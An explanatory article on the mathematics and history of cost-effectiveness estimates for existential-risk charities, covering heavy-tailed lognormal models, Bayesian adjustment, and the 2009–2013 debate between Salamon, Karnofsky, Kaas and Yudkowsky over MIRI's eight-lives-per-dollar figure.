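# Cost-effectiveness estimates for existential-risk research organisations, and whether they can be trusted

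## How a model of a research group produces a heavy tail

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A number of research organisations, many of which depend on donations, look for ways to reduce these risks. A cost-effectiveness estimate for one of these organisations is a calculation of how much good it does per unit of money, such as lives saved per dollar. Donors and analysts have made such estimates since 2009. The estimates are often enormous and extremely uncertain, and most of the total tends to come from a few extreme scenarios. Critics doubt that donors can learn much from such a large number when it depends on so many guesses.

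Much of this pattern comes from the arithmetic. It would appear for almost any group whose effect nobody can observe, whatever the group's merits.

A researcher can test a malaria charity by giving bed nets to some villages before others and counting deaths in both, but no such comparison is possible for extinction because there is only one humanity. We would see a century without a catastrophe if the research had worked, but also if the danger had never been real. A group's papers and the people it has trained are limited evidence, because it is unclear whether good papers lower the chance of extinction. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, faced this problem when it gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does technical research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI. It explained the grant at some length because it and others had found MIRI's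 work hard to assess.

So the modeller breaks the effect into parts, puts a number on each part and multiplies.

### The chain of factors

The models differ in detail, but the usual form is a product of five factors divided by a cost:

$$\text{good per dollar} = \frac{p \times r \times g \times c \times V}{C}$$

- *p* is the probability of the catastrophe.
- *r* is the share of that probability which research, all of it together, could remove.
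- *g* is the group's share of the research.
- *c* is the counterfactual adjustment, the part of the group's work that would not have happened anyway. If another funder would have paid, or another team would have written the same papers, *c* is small.
- *V* is the value at stake, such as the number of lives a catastrophe would end or prevent.
- *C* is the cost.

In a made-up example, the probability of catastrophe is 3%, research could remove a tenth of it, the group does 1% of that research, and half of the group's work is work nobody else would have done. Multiplying these gives 0.000015, or 15 chances in a million. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is 120,000 lives saved in expectation, or about $83 per life if the group spends $10 million.

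The first of the five factors has had the most attention. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records on more ordinary questions, was 0.38%. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another exercise, in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked through it together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

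*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that discusses the tournament's figures, gives reasons why such gaps do not close. Extinction by AI has no class of similar past events to count, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. There is also no theory for AI like the physical one that links the frequency of small asteroid impacts to that of large ones. Forecasters' track records don't help either, because in practice they can't reveal who habitually inflates tiny risks. In the essay's example, one forecaster always knows the true probability, and a second gives the same forecasts except that he never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first outscores the second, one would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

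The essay applies this argument to governments and allows that forecasts may help private decision makers, presumably including donors. That does not make a donor's estimate any better founded. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which favours building models, grants that the forecasts rest partly on abstract arguments about how future systems will behave, and that nobody can test those arguments today.

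The second factor is harder to estimate, because it is the effect of research on a danger that has not yet arisen. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, shows how much depends on it even when the other assumptions are modest. He counts only existing lives and values each at $10 million, a figure American policymakers commonly use. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, and if the risk comes within two decades, spending 5% of national income a year on it could be justified. But he adds that this depends on how effective the spending is, which is what a donor comparing two research groups needs to know.

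Multiplying *r* by *g* can also mislead, because it values the average unit of research, while a donor funds the next one, which is likely to achieve less if others have already taken the best opportunities. A project abstract on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, describes a proposed model of extra spending on AI safety that allows for diminishing returns, and a plan to get several inputs by asking experts. Allowing for diminishing returns corrects the structure of the chain, but the inputs are still judgements.

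*V* is at most about 8 billion if the modeller counts only people now alive. Counting everyone who might ever live removes that limit, and *V* can then dominate the other four factors.

### From single numbers to distributions

If a modeller enters a single number for each factor, the model produces a single number that doesn't show how uncertain each entry was. The modeller can instead enter a probability distribution for each factor, which describes how likely each possible value is. These probabilities are degrees of belief. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), written for studies of exposure to pollutants, distinguishes this "Bayesian" sense of probability from the older one, in which a probability is a frequency over many repeated trials. Extinction offers no repeated trials, so only the Bayesian sense is available.

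A prior is what a donor believes about a charity's cost-effectiveness before taking a particular estimate into account, and a posterior is what the donor believes afterwards. If the estimate is noisy, the posterior should differ only a little from the prior, which is the idea behind Bayesian adjustment.

The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving none has an expected value of 10 lives, although neither outcome saves 10 lives.

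Simple formulas for the expected value exist only for some distributions and some models, so most modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each factor from the distribution the modeller has entered for it, multiplies the values and records the result. After many thousands of rounds, the results approximate the product's distribution, and their average approximates its expected value.

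When a model multiplies many uncertain factors, using a point estimate for each can make a plausible outcome look almost impossible. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, give a toy example in which the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is fixed at its midpoint of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 with intelligent life, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If the factors are instead drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy has no intelligent life 21.45% of the time.

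The average is 100 inhabited stars whether the factors are fixed or drawn at random. But the random draws show that a minority of results, in which most of the factors happen to come out high, hold that average up, while a great many fall far below it. Sandberg and colleagues then randomly recombined the values that published papers had given for each factor of the Drake equation, the standard seven-factor formula for the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The median result was 100 civilisations, and the mean was 53 million.

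### Five uncertain factors, multiplied

Suppose charity A has a known cost and the five uncertain factors above. For each, the modeller gives a best guess and a 90% interval that runs from a tenth of the guess to ten times the guess. This may look extravagantly vague. For the probability of catastrophe it is, if anything, tame: it implies that the middle half of the distribution spans a factor of 6.6, and the middle half of the AI experts' answers in the 2022 tournament spanned a factor of 48. (Disagreement between people is a different thing from one person's uncertainty, though Sandberg and colleagues used the first as a stand-in for the second.)

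We can model each factor as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows the bell curve. We choose this distribution because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards the bell curve, so a product of many independent positive factors tends towards the lognormal. *Analysis and application of multiplicative stochastic process with a sample-dependent lower bound* (2022) gives this as the reason the lognormal appears in so many settings. When the factors are themselves lognormal and independent, their product is exactly lognormal, and we can calculate it by hand.

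A bell curve has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. The natural logarithm of ten is 2.303, so each factor has a log standard deviation (the standard deviation of its logarithm) of 2.303 ÷ 1.645, or about 1.40. The variances of independent terms add, so the logarithm of the product of the five factors has a variance of 5 × 1.40², about 9.80, and a standard deviation σ of about 3.13.

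With μ for the centre of the logarithm, a lognormal distribution has

$$\text{median} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}, \qquad \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

For charity A, the mean is e^4.90, or about 134, times the median. A modeller who multiplies five best guesses gets the median, which implies $83 a life, while averaging over the uncertainty in the same beliefs gives the mean, which implies 62 cents a life. Because the mean grows exponentially with σ² while the median stays the same, the less the modeller claims to know about A, the more cost-effective A looks on average.

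For a lognormal distribution, the share of the mean that comes from the top 1% of draws is Φ(σ − 2.326), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For A, this share is about 79%, and the top 0.1% of draws alone supply about half of the mean. About 94% of draws fall below the mean.

A distribution is heavy-tailed, in the sense used here, if its extreme values are common enough, or large enough, to dominate its mean. The mathematical definition is slightly different. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024), a paper on machine learning, defines a heavy tail as one where the probability of exceeding a given value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Every lognormal meets this definition, even if its extreme values contribute little to the mean. With σ at 0.5, for example, the top 1% of draws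 supply only 3.4% of the mean. The trouble with A therefore comes from its width as much as its shape.

The width also defeats the simulation. The standard error of a simulated mean, a measure of how far it typically strays from the true one, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of draws. For a lognormal, relative to the mean, that is

$$\frac{\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2}-1}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

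With σ at 3.13, the numerator is again about 134, since for large σ it nearly equals the ratio of mean to median. Ten thousand draws means dividing it by 100, which gives a standard error of 134% of the mean. Reducing that to 10% takes about 1.8 million draws. The error is this large because over a quarter of A's mean comes from results rarer than one in ten thousand, and a run of ten thousand may contain none, one or two of them. As a result, most runs give an estimate that is too low, and a few give one that is far too high.

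Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had the same problem on a larger scale with a model it published in 2023 for comparing charitable causes. Each run drew 150,000 samples, but when the model allowed for a long future, the average value of work on existential risk was still positive in some runs and negative in others. The average became stable only after billions of samples.

More computing fixes that error, but not the error that comes from poor information about the tails of the inputs. When the tails of a model's output do not stabilise, EPA advises analysts to check the quality of their information about the input tails, and notes that this is typically where they know least. Charity A's modeller might have good reasons for a best guess and weaker ones for the limits of a 90% interval, but has hardly any for the shape of the distribution beyond those limits, which strongly affects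 the mean.

### How the tail decides a ranking

Suppose a second charity, B, does work that is better understood. Its median is ten times A's, and its log standard deviation is 0.5. In units of A's median, B's mean is 10 × e^0.125, or 11.3, and A's is 134. A donor who ranks by expected value picks A, because its mean is about twelve times B's. But if we draw a value for each charity, B's is higher about 77% of the time.

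Both figures are correct. The first concerns the average over everything that might be true, and the second concerns which charity probably does more good. For most ordinary purchases, the option with the higher average is also the one that is probably better. Here A has the higher average but B probably does more good, because A's average depends heavily on cases that are almost certainly not true. Counting A's best 4% of draws as zero would lower its mean to B's.

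The ranking is also less secure than a factor of twelve suggests. The table changes one assumption about A at a time, keeping A's median at 1 and B's mean at 11.3.

| Assumption about A's five factors | A's mean | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval from a tenth to ten times the median | 134 | A |
| 90% interval from a fifth to five times | 11.0 | B |
| 90% interval from a twentieth to twenty times | about 4,000 | A |
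| Logarithm spread evenly from a tenth to ten times, nothing outside | 46 | A |
| Correlation of −0.1 between the logs of every pair | 19 | A |
| Correlation of +0.1 | about 950 | A |
| Correlation of +0.3 | about 48,000 | A |

In the second row, narrowing the uncertainty on all five factors from "within ten times" to "within five times" cuts A's mean from 134 to 11 and puts B ahead. Yet few people could explain why they chose one range over the other for, say, the share of risk that research can remove. A second page of guidance, EPA's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, warns that in its own field, too, the tails of the output are very sensitive to the shape of the input distributions.

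The lognormal is slightly wrong for this chain because the first four factors are proportions, which cannot exceed one, while a lognormal has no upper limit. If the median probability of catastrophe is 3% and the interval runs from 0.3% to 30%, then 0.6% of draws give a probability above 100%, and these impossible draws contribute about 13% of the factor's mean. A careful modeller caps these factors at one, which trims their tails and leaves *V* as the only factor with no upper limit. Rethink Priorities found something similar in its own model, where the value of reducing existential risk depended most on how long humanity's successors last and how fast they spread through space.

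A donor who chooses A has roughly a three in four chance of having picked the less effective charity. Whether that is reasonable is part of the debate over fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a certain modest one. A's true mean may also be lower than 134, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse).

### Correlated factors and harmful research

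The last three rows of the table drop the assumption that the factors are independent. The tail grows if the factors tend to be high together, because their extremes coincide, and shrinks if one tends to be low when another is high, because they partly cancel. A correlation of plus or minus 0.1 is too weak for anyone to detect by introspection, but it multiplies or divides A's mean by about seven.

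There are reasons to expect both positive and negative correlations in a real chain. If advanced AI is very hard to make safe, the probability of catastrophe is high and the share that research can remove is low, so *p* and *r* are negatively correlated. Very powerful AI could also raise both the danger and the size of the future that survivors would have, which would make *p* and *V* positively correlated. Independence also matters within *p*, since analysts often build it from several layers of protection that must all fail. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for a thinker with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relations between the layers make doom more probable than it first seems.

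The EPA recommends that analysts who suspect a correlation but lack data try a range of assumed correlations and report the results. Rethink Priorities disclosed that it drew its parameters independently, and conceded that the correlations it had left out "may be decisive". Readers can apply the EPA's advice to any such model. A ranking deserves some attention if it stays the same under an assumed correlation of 0.1 or -0.1, but many rankings of charities like A will change.

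All of this assumes that the research helps, but it might not. A technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes the system easier to sell, and the money can speed up work on more dangerous systems. Research can also lead to the release of a dangerous system, because a developer bears only a small part of the loss from a global catastrophe and so will accept more danger than everyone else would want. If safety work brings a system's danger just below the developer's limit, the developer will release a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, and the world may be worse off than without the work.

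There is even disagreement about whether faster progress does good or harm. An analysis on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell used answers from a 2008 conference survey on global catastrophic risk in a simple model, and found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. Different values for a few parameters, all very hard to estimate, would have reversed the result.

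The usual model multiplies positive factors, such as lognormal variables, so its result is always positive and cannot represent a project that does nothing or causes harm. Modellers can fix this by adding a random event that determines in each draw whether the project helps, does nothing or backfires. Rethink Priorities does this, with a "nontrivial" default chance of backfiring for work on AI.

If harm is equally likely in every draw, and as large as the benefit would have been, a 30% chance of harm lowers A's mean from 134 to 54. The mean can fall much further if harm is most likely where the stakes are highest. Suppose A's work backfires in 10% of ordinary draws but in two thirds of the top 1%. It then helps in 89% of all draws and its median is still positive, but its mean is −13. Rethink Priorities gives a similar example from its own model, in which the expected value of work on existential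 risk "might turn out to be massively negative" if projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity colonises space fastest.

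## The estimate of eight lives saved per dollar, 2009 to 2013

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013), presented an early calculation of this kind in 2009 at the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Her talk was titled "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". The New Atlantis (2009), a journal that covered the conference live, reported that she opened at length on why people should write down estimates instead of acting from habit, then hurried through the numbers and ended with a call to fund AI research and the Institute.

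### Four probabilities

*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a forum post inspired by the talk, lists her four inputs:

- an 80% chance that people eventually build advanced AI, if nothing else ends humanity first
- an 80% chance that such an AI, without safeguards, kills everyone
- a 40% chance that we manage to build the safeguards
- a 30% chance that current work is the reason we manage

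Their product is 7.68%, which became "7 percent" in accounts of the talk. This is the chance that current work prevents the end of the world, though the reporter for The New Atlantis guessed that it was the chance of the world ending. With 7 billion lives at stake, 7% is 490 million lives in expectation. An estimate of eight lives per dollar therefore implies a cost of about $61 million.

Together, the first two inputs make *p*, the probability of catastrophe in the chain set out earlier, 64%. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI this century. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since the 3% already allows for whatever safety work people do. Still, replacing 64% with 3% lowers the estimate from 8 lives per dollar to 0.375, or $2.67 per life. People arguing about the estimate at the time put the best international aid at roughly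 $1,000 per life, so AI research would still look hundreds of times better.

The claim therefore depends on the other two inputs, which together imply that work already under way in 2009 would remove 12% of the danger. The 30% has to be counterfactual, which means that the people who eventually make AI safe would have failed without the Institute's papers, not just that they once read them. Dividing by $61 million also assigns every dollar an equal share of the 7%, from the first dollar to the last.

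Salamon's other talk at the same Summit, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, gave reasons for the second input. Its central argument is that almost any goal, if pursued by a powerful enough mind, would be better served by rearranging the matter that people are made of and live on. The talk describes safe design as difficult and worth attention, which supports working on it but gives little reason to choose 40% over 4%.

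The result in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* also depends on whether intelligence is "clean", meaning that a neat mathematical theory can describe it, or "messy", so that people build it partly by experiment. The writer gave the clean case a 20% chance and the messy case 60%. The Institute was preparing for the clean case. If its work helps only in that case, the 7% falls to 1.4% and the eight lives to 1.6. The writer thought that in the messy case, giving to the Institute might even do slight harm by drawing attention away from the kind of AI that was coming. Today's leading systems are messy in this sense, because developers train them rather than derive them from a theory.

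### The estimate in a fundraiser

The figure was publicly used mainly in the discussion under Singularity Institute's *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), a campaign in which large donors matched small ones. One reader doubted that the Institute could do more with his money than a charity that hands out malaria nets. A supporter cited the estimate of eight lives per dollar from Salamon's talk, and added that the Institute had planned an academic paper on the subject but had not finished it.

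Another reader calculated that saving eight lives per dollar, out of 7 billion, is equivalent to about a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction for each dollar. At that rate, doubling the Institute's budget for a year would give about a 1 in 2,000 chance, which implies a budget of around $500,000. He didn't find this obviously crazy, but it was a higher chance than he would assign to an organisation merely because it claimed to reduce the risk.

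A third participant thought the inputs were high and saw no justification for them in the talk. He also argued that a figure like eight lives per dollar should have a low prior probability, so it takes a lot of evidence to establish one. Karnofsky would soon express the same objection mathematically. The participant guessed that all research on existential risk, with unlimited money, might lower the total risk by about 1%. He thought even that could be a gross overestimate, because people are bad at judging small probabilities.

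### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published his argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), while the fundraiser was still running. He objected to calculating a donation's expected value from an explicit formula full of rough guesses and then acting on the result, because such a formula leaves out what we already know about how much good charities tend to do. He did not object to trying to do the most good in expectation.

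Suppose that the true effectiveness of charities follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An analyst estimates one charity at *X*, with an error that also follows a bell curve and has standard deviation *s*. The best guess is then an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{0 \times 1 + X \times \frac{1}{s^2}}{1 + \frac{1}{s^2}} = \frac{X}{1+s^2}$$

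If the estimate is 10 and its error is 1, the posterior mean is 5. If the error is 10 instead, the posterior mean is 10/101, or about 0.1. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates would average out to the truth, but the second is nearly worthless because an error that large could easily produce an estimate of 10 for an ordinary charity.

*Error adjusted expected value* (2011), a philosophy blog's response to the post, explained what the post implied for existential risk. It argued that we should give nearly full weight to a well-established chance that a large asteroid will hit the earth this century, but that the same percentage should barely change our prior beliefs if it is somebody's rough guess about a frightening future technology.

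The first post holds the estimate fixed and varies the error. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a second post of the same year, Karnofsky let the two grow together, on the view that the most spectacular estimates come from the roughest calculations. If the error equals the estimate itself, so that *s* = *X*, the formula becomes

$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{X}{1+X^2}$$

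The posterior mean rises to a peak of 0.5 at *X* = 1 and then falls, so above that point a charity with a higher estimate should be expected to do less good. If *n* independent estimates agree on *X*, their combined error is smaller and the posterior mean becomes *nX*/(*n* + *X*²), which peaks at a higher value of *X*.

| Estimate *X* | Posterior mean, one estimate | Posterior mean, 100 independent estimates that agree |
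|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The fall occurs because the evidence does not get stronger as the claim gets bigger. When the error equals the estimate, a result of *X* is always 1.65 times as likely from a charity whose true value is *X* as from one whose true value is 0. Meanwhile, the prior's density at *X* drops as e^(−*X*²/2). GiveWell therefore advised requiring a charity's estimate to clear a minimum bar, and beyond that looking at how robust the evidence is rather than how large the estimate is.

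The formula lowers Salamon's figure drastically. If one standard deviation is the good that the best aid does, one life saved per $1,000, then eight lives per dollar is an estimate of 8,000 standard deviations. The posterior mean is 1/8,000 of a standard deviation, or one life per $8 million.

Karnofsky offered the model as a defence of the intuition that something that seems too good to be true probably isn't true. He thought people could rarely make the adjustment well with an explicit formula, and he did not propose that donors run this calculation. GiveWell describes its prior as unusually pessimistic. Until it sees strong evidence, it assumes that a charity falls far short of what it promises donors.

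### The review of 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky assessed the organisation itself in a post titled *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, and advised against donating to it. The Institute hoped to design a "Friendly" AI that would pursue human values on its own initiative. Karnofsky thought that any powerful system set to maximise such a goal would be extremely dangerous if its designers had made a mistake. He suggested "tool" AI as a safer alternative, which would work out answers and show them to people, as a mapping program shows a route, but leave people to act on them. He also found little evidence that the Institute's staff were well suited to the task, few endorsements from impressive outsiders, and signs of poor management.

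Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, replied that tool AI was not a simple solution, because a program able to find good plans for us must already search through the consequences of actions, and people would still need to know that it was searching for the right thing. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, accepted many of the organisational criticisms and described what the Institute had begun to change.

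The charge that the Institute's approach is dangerous matters more to the estimate than the complaints about management. If the approach raises the risk, the true value is below zero. The 2011 formulas only shrink a positive estimate towards zero, so neither can turn it into a negative one.

### The rebuttal of 2013

MIRI then paid for a reply to the 2011 posts, Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). Kaas accepts that one should combine an estimate with a prior, and he begins with an example in Karnofsky's favour. Before any research, a donor thinks that an imaginary product, the metawidget, has a 49.99% chance of being worth 0, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. The modest outcome contributes 0.5 to the expected value and the extreme one 0.01, a ratio of 50:1. An analysis then puts the value at 100. Such analyses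 are right half the time and otherwise pick one of the three values at random, so they give an answer of 100 two thirds of the time if the true value is 100 and one sixth of the time if it is not. The evidence therefore favours 100 by four to one, and the ratio of 50:1 becomes 50:4, so the extreme outcome still contributes little to the expected value.

The example's result depends on the donor's starting probability of 0.01% for the extreme outcome. If that probability had been 1 in 800, the same analysis would have left the two contributions about equal, and at any higher probability the extreme outcome would have dominated. Kaas objects that the starting assumptions in Karnofsky's models determine the result in the same way, before any evidence is considered.

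He also makes a lesser objection, that the prior may be counted twice. The formula assumes a raw, unbiased measurement. If the analyst has already adjusted the figure for her own doubts, a donor who shrinks it again applies the same doubt twice. In Karnofsky's first example, an analyst who saw 10 with an error of 1 would report 5 as her honest best guess, and a donor who mistook this for raw data would cut it to 2.5. Karnofsky replied, in the comments on Kaas's post, that he had never recommended applying the same doubt in both places. The objection is sound, but it only partly defends Salamon's estimate. Her four probabilities presumably reflect her doubts about AI and about safeguards. They don't account for how rarely a charity turns out to be thousands of times better than good aid, which is the information Karnofsky wanted to add.

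The more serious complaint is that a normal prior gives almost no weight to extreme values. Ten standard deviations from the mean, its density is e^(−50) of the density at the mean, or about 2 in 10²². For Salamon's figure, on the scale used above, the exponent is minus 32 million, and no evidence that a person could gather would overcome that. Yudkowsky had already noticed that in Karnofsky's first example, where the prior and the error both have standard deviation 1, an estimate of 10 should turn up less than once in a trillion tries, so anyone who got one should suspect the prior.

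The historical record doesn't fit the bell curve either. Carl Shulman, whom Kaas cites, pointed out that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a charity more than seven standard deviations above the median should occur once in hundreds of billions. The philosopher Nick Beckstead defended Karnofsky on this point. If the prior describes what one could reasonably have expected of a project beforehand, a few very successful projects don't refute it, just as a few soaring shares don't show that anyone could have known they were cheap. This is a fair reply about lucky successes, but it is weaker for vaccination, because experiments and government statistics show the advantage and a donor can know of it before giving.

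Both formulas also put the bell curve on effectiveness itself. Karnofsky had said that a lognormal prior would fit the same framework, and he later reported that a lognormal version of his analysis, with the right formula for the mean, looked much the same. We can see how much survives. Let the logarithm of effectiveness have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the error in the logarithm equal the logarithm of the estimate, *L*. The expected value is then

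$$\exp\left(\frac{L + L^2/2}{1+L^2}\right)$$

which peaks at about 2.2 and sinks back towards 1.65, the mean of the prior. A gigantic estimate is now merely uninformative, whereas in the original model it counted against the charity. And if the error is a constant factor, so that a large estimate is as likely as a small one to be off by ten times, a higher estimate always raises the posterior. So the claim that a bigger number can be a bad sign depends on particular assumptions about the prior and the error.

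### The asteroid check

To find out how sceptical a prior would have to be, Kaas assumes that either an estimate is right or the true value is zero. He starts with asteroids, a risk that scientists can measure. One like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hits the earth about once in a hundred million years, a one in a million chance per century. Preventing such an impact saves about 10,000 existing lives in expectation and a millionth of humanity's future. Surveys costing roughly $100 million ruled out an impact of this size in the near term, which works out to about $10,000 per existing life saved, plus one ten-billionth of the future for each of those lives.

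Counting only present lives, the surveys were ten times less cost-effective than aid that saves a life for $1,000. They match that aid only for someone who values humanity's whole future at ten times the lives of everyone now alive. The check does give a well-understood case in which a small sum bought a real reduction in extinction risk, so a prior that rules out such cases is too strict. But it doesn't show that such projects beat malaria nets for a donor who cares only about people now living.

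Salamon's estimate differs in that it favours AI research even when only present lives count. At eight lives per dollar, AI research beats aid by a factor of 8,000, and Kaas concludes that a donor should prefer aid only if the chance that the estimate is right is below roughly 1 in 10,000. He grants that the comparison favours AI, because it sets research on what to do about a risk against charities that hand out nets, and research on how best to give aid might also score better than those charities. His calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI research does harm. If the estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and a backfire would kill as many people as success would save, then a chance of backfire even slightly above 1 in 1,000 would make the expected number of lives saved negative.

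Karnofsky replied that his prior was about how good an action is compared with other actions, counting all its consequences. A person saved from malaria may help others, who help others in turn, so aid also has a small chance of greatly affecting the distant future, which narrows the gap between aid and AI research. Kaas had tried to quantify one such path, in which saving lives increases growth and growth brings forward the settlement of space. He supposed that a country of 100 million people changes the date of settlement by one month. On that assumption, saving one of its citizens does as much for the future as reducing the chance of extinction by one in billions of billions, which is far too little to matter. But growth could also make extinction more or less likely, and even a tiny effect on that probability would outweigh the gain from settling space sooner. Kaas acknowledges this and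 leaves the size and direction of the effect open.

### Yudkowsky against tiny probabilities

In the same discussion, Karnofsky said that he and Kaas agreed on something more important, and he accepted the title of the post. He wrote that his argument defeats a charity that makes no strong case for its own effect and relies on the idea that even a tiny chance of saving the world is worth paying for. He called this reasoning "Pascal's Mugging", after Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a stranger who demands a few dollars and promises, in return, to use magical powers to save an unimaginable number of lives.

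Yudkowsky objected that he had invented the term to describe a fallacy, and that people working on existential risk should not argue from small probabilities at all. He argued that some ways of reducing the risk have at least a middling chance of working, so donors who can choose freely should fund those instead of long shots. He also thought that arguing honestly means responding to facts and objections, which people avoid when they say the probability can be as small as you like.

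Another commenter then linked to the 2011 fundraiser, which cited eight lives saved per dollar and odds of 1 in 2,000. Before watching Salamon's talk, Yudkowsky promised to disown its argument if it gave Friendly AI no better than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. When he watched it, he found the 7% figure. He thought the talk's 80% chance of AI ever arriving was rather low, and its 20% chance of surviving an AI without safeguards very generous. But a 7% chance of a huge success seemed to him an ordinary reason to act, much like the reason for founding an internet company.

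In the same estimate, 7% is the chance that the whole effort succeeds and matters, and 1 in 2,000 is the amount that one extra year's budget adds to that chance. Yudkowsky accepted that any single contribution to a large project has a tiny chance of being decisive, as a single vote does in an election, but he rejected a tiny chance for the project as a whole.

That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the figure of eight lives per dollar to a donor who doubts the last input. Yudkowsky thought 30% was arguably too low, since anyone who solved the problem would probably owe something to MIRI. A commenter replied that this was not enough, because the input is the chance that everyone dies without MIRI's work and survives with it. Suppose the donor puts that chance at 1 in 500. The chance for the whole project is then about 1 in 2,000, the level at which Yudkowsky had promised to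 disown the argument. At the same cost of $61 million, the estimate is then about $17 per life, and a donor who trusts the formula would still prefer the project to malaria nets. By Yudkowsky's own standard, a low cost per life is a reason to donate only if the project also has a fair chance of working.

### How much scepticism the tail justifies

Karnofsky and Kaas eventually agreed that the size of the adjustment depends on whether, as Karnofsky put it, the prior probability of doing at least *X* amount of good falls faster than *X* rises. If it falls more slowly, the largest imaginable promises dominate every decision, and one should pay the mugger. Karnofsky took that as a reason to reject such priors.

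Priors that fall fast enough still differ enormously from one another. Kaas gives the example of a power law in which the chance of saving at least *X* lives per million dollars is (10/*X*)^1.5. Under this prior, one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Odds of one in a million are less hopeless than they sound, because the United States alone has over a million registered non-profits and few of them are trying to do the most good per dollar. Even learning that a charity is not, for example, a donkey sanctuary improves its odds.

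The stakes also rise as the odds fall. The second charity does a hundred times as much good and is a thousand times rarer, so evidence ten times as strong makes up the difference. In general, with an exponent *a* in place of 1.5, a claim *k* times as large needs evidence about *k*^(*a*−1) times as strong. Salamon's claim, at 8,000 times the value of aid, needs evidence stronger by these factors:

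| Exponent of the prior's tail | Extra strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | about 90 times |
| 2 | 8,000 times |

An analysis like the one in the metawidget example, which favours its answer by four to one, would be strong enough in the first case but far too weak in the other two. How strongly a real estimate favours its answer depends on how often people produce enormous figures for projects that achieve nothing. Kaas thought this was rare, because most ineffective charities never produce a plausible calculation of this kind, while Karnofsky thought it was common and said that few such projects had worked out.

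Kaas replied to Karnofsky's reading of history that a few failures prove little when each project had claimed only a 10% chance of success. The arithmetic is correct. It would take about 85 failures in a row to make such claims 8,000 times less credible relative to the view that such projects never succeed. But with an exponent of 1.1, a handful of failures would matter, because the evidence then has so little margin.

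Karnofsky was right that a donor should mark down Salamon's figure, but the 2011 formulas exaggerate by how much, as Kaas argued. Neither of them fitted the tail of the prior to data on real charities, which others tried to do from 2015 with lognormal priors. GiveWell itself moved the correction to an earlier stage. The main safeguard in its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* is to adjust the key inputs sceptically before multiplying them. For Salamon's calculation, that would mean scrutinising the 40% and the 30% first.

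## How the choice of prior decided the verdict on MIRI, 2015 to 2017

Karnofsky and Kaas used their priors as illustrations, and neither proposed to choose a charity by running the formula. Between 2015 and 2017, Michael Dickens did use it to decide where to send his own donations, and a group of volunteers in Oxford used it to decide where to give £10,000. Both began with an enormous cost-effectiveness estimate for AI safety. How much the prior reduced that estimate depended on the prior's width, which nobody knew how to measure.

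### How Dickens adjusted an estimate

Dickens measured value in units of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. An intervention with a value of 11 does 11 times as much direct good per dollar as GiveDirectly. He started with a prior for how good interventions tend to be, estimated each one's value from its own inputs, and combined the two with Bayes' theorem. He planned to donate wherever the resulting expected value was highest.

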